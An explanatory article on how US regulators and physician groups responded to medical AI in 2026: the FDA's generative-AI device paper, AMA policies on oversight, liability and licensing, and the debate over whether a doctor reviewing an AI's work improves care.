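In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency faces a problem because a generative model can produce an almost unlimited number of different answers, while a conventional device gives a limited range of outputs that a manufacturer can test. Owens reported that one idea in the paper was to assess generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated.

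The AMA published its own proposals in October and called for "risk-based oversight" that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Under this approach, checks get stricter as the possible harm grows, so software that suggests an insulin dose would face stricter checks than software that explains a leaflet. The FDA already regulates devices this way, and in August it asked whether the approach is still enough for generative AI. Any disagreement will be about how to measure the risk of a tool that can answer almost any question.

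The AMA issued several other documents that month. On October 1 it joined five other physician organizations, representing family doctors, pediatricians, obstetricians, internists and surgeons, in a joint statement on AI's role in health care. The title of the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) uses the AMA's preferred term instead of "artificial intelligence". The AMA also proposed a liability framework calling for "clear accountability".

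Another framework dealt with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own instead of answering one request at a time. Gleeson (2026) covered its release in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*. Bruce reported its central idea, that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, along with four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure. The word "earn" suggests that AI could have some clinical authority one day, which is a softer position than the June resolution's.

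#### November: not a doctor, and not licensed as one

In November the AMA adopted a policy against presenting AI as a doctor, which it described as drawing a "clear line" between a tool that supports health care and the practice of medicine. In a related article, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, the AMA extended the point to licensing. Because states license physicians, the policy binds only the AMA's lobbyists.

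Bressman and colleagues had already proposed licensing clinical AI, according to an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) in January. Under their plan, AI would be rigorously trained before release and then work under supervision, as young doctors do. Bressman said that doctors already widely use these tools, which are "skirting any actual regulatory oversight", and offered licensing as an alternative to the FDA's current approval process. Eve Rittenberg, a primary care physician at Harvard who co-wrote an editorial on the plan, welcomed it as new.

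The AMA's policy and the FDA's idea are compatible. A regulator could examine an AI system as strictly as a medical board examines a graduate, then approve it as a device without calling it a physician. The AMA's policy rules out giving AI the legal status of a physician, which lets human doctors practice and prescribe without supervision.

#### How the policies compare with the survey

Nothing shows that the survey led to any of these policies. The Center for Digital Health and AI ran the survey, the House of Delegates votes on policy, and the AMA was already using the term "augmented intelligence" in 2023 to make its point about replacement. This table compares the AMA's requests with matching survey results, though the AMA did not necessarily have those results in mind.

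| What the AMA asked for | Nearest result in the 2026 survey |
|---|---|
| Clear accountability for AI errors | Ranked first of seven regulatory actions |
| FDA oversight of generative AI devices | Oversight of AI devices ranked third of seven |
| Physician review of insurers' AI decisions | Rules on insurers' use of AI ranked fifth of seven |
| Training before using AI in records | 92% wanted more training |
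| AI used only at a physician's direction | None published |
| Enduring responsibilities for physicians | None published |
| AI not called a doctor or licensed as one | None published |

The AMA's practical requests have some support among respondents. Doctors may well agree with its requests about the physician's place in medicine too, but the survey doesn't show whether they do, because the published results don't cover whether AI should ever act without a doctor. The AMA could easily have listed some tasks, such as renewing a blood pressure prescription, and asked which ones AI could safely do alone.

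The AMA represents physicians, and physicians' incomes depend partly on which work the law reserves for them. Like the AMA's other interests in AI, this is a reason to read the survey carefully, but it is not evidence that anyone changed the answers. This interest also doesn't clearly favor a high figure for use, because widespread use supports both the AMA's argument that doctors should lead on AI and the view that AI is ready to do more of their work.

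### Whether AI needs a doctor in the loop

Two days before Owens reported on the August framework, JAMA, the AMA's own journal, published an opinion piece that made nearly the opposite case. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and his coauthors argued that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect that by 2030 AI will work better without a doctor in some medical workflows, maybe many.

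They claim that keeping a human in the loop could make care worse. For example, suppose AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. A doctor reviews all 100 and corrects 4 of the 10 errors, but also changes 5 of the 90 right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 89 correct, one fewer than the AI got alone.

In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the doctor wrongly overrules. Review raises accuracy only if

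*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*).

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time (*e*) and the doctor catches 40% of its errors (*c*), the doctor can overrule about 4% of the right answers before the review adds more errors than it removes. If *e* falls to 2%, that limit drops below 1%, so the doctor has to be more careful not to overrule right answers as the AI improves. *c* may also be low. In the 2025 simulation of AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors missed about two-thirds of the drafts with errors.

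The formula gives all errors equal weight, even though preventing one fatal overdose does more good than several needless blood tests do harm. It also assumes that the AI has the facts it needs, but in a real clinic somebody may first have to notice them, such as a patient's limp.

Emanuel and colleagues also argued that AI threatens doctors' skills, which would lower *c* further over time. This is their weakest point so far, because the few studies of skill loss, nearly all on colonoscopy, have conflicting results.

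Whyte responded to both the piece and the general idea in an interview with Owens. Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want to go to an emergency room and "be treated by an LLM". Whyte also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practicing medicine, and called medicine "an art".

The chest pain example favors the AMA's argument because an emergency room has to examine the patient, run tests quickly and sometimes restart a heart. Emanuel and colleagues were writing about cognitive tasks in some workflows, so adjusting a blood pressure drug from home readings would be a fairer test of their claim. Whyte's other reply is about what counts as medicine, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that patients do better when a doctor checks the AI's work.

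A physician writing for Advisory Board (2026) defended the AMA's side from experience, recalling cases in which the data gave no reason to act but something felt wrong, and acting on that instinct changed the outcome. Such cases do happen, and they are a real argument against leaving everything to software that relies only on the record. But doctors are much more likely to remember them than equally relevant cases in which instinct led to a pointless scan.

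Whether patients do better with AI alone, a doctor alone, or a doctor reviewing the AI can be tested one task at a time, and the answer could easily differ between tasks. A trial could randomly assign patients who need one routine task, such as a change in medication, to one of the three and compare how they do. Utah already has a pilot in which AI handles drug prescriptions autonomously. Owens noted that the questions of who is liable for an AI's errors and how to pay for its care remain largely unaddressed.
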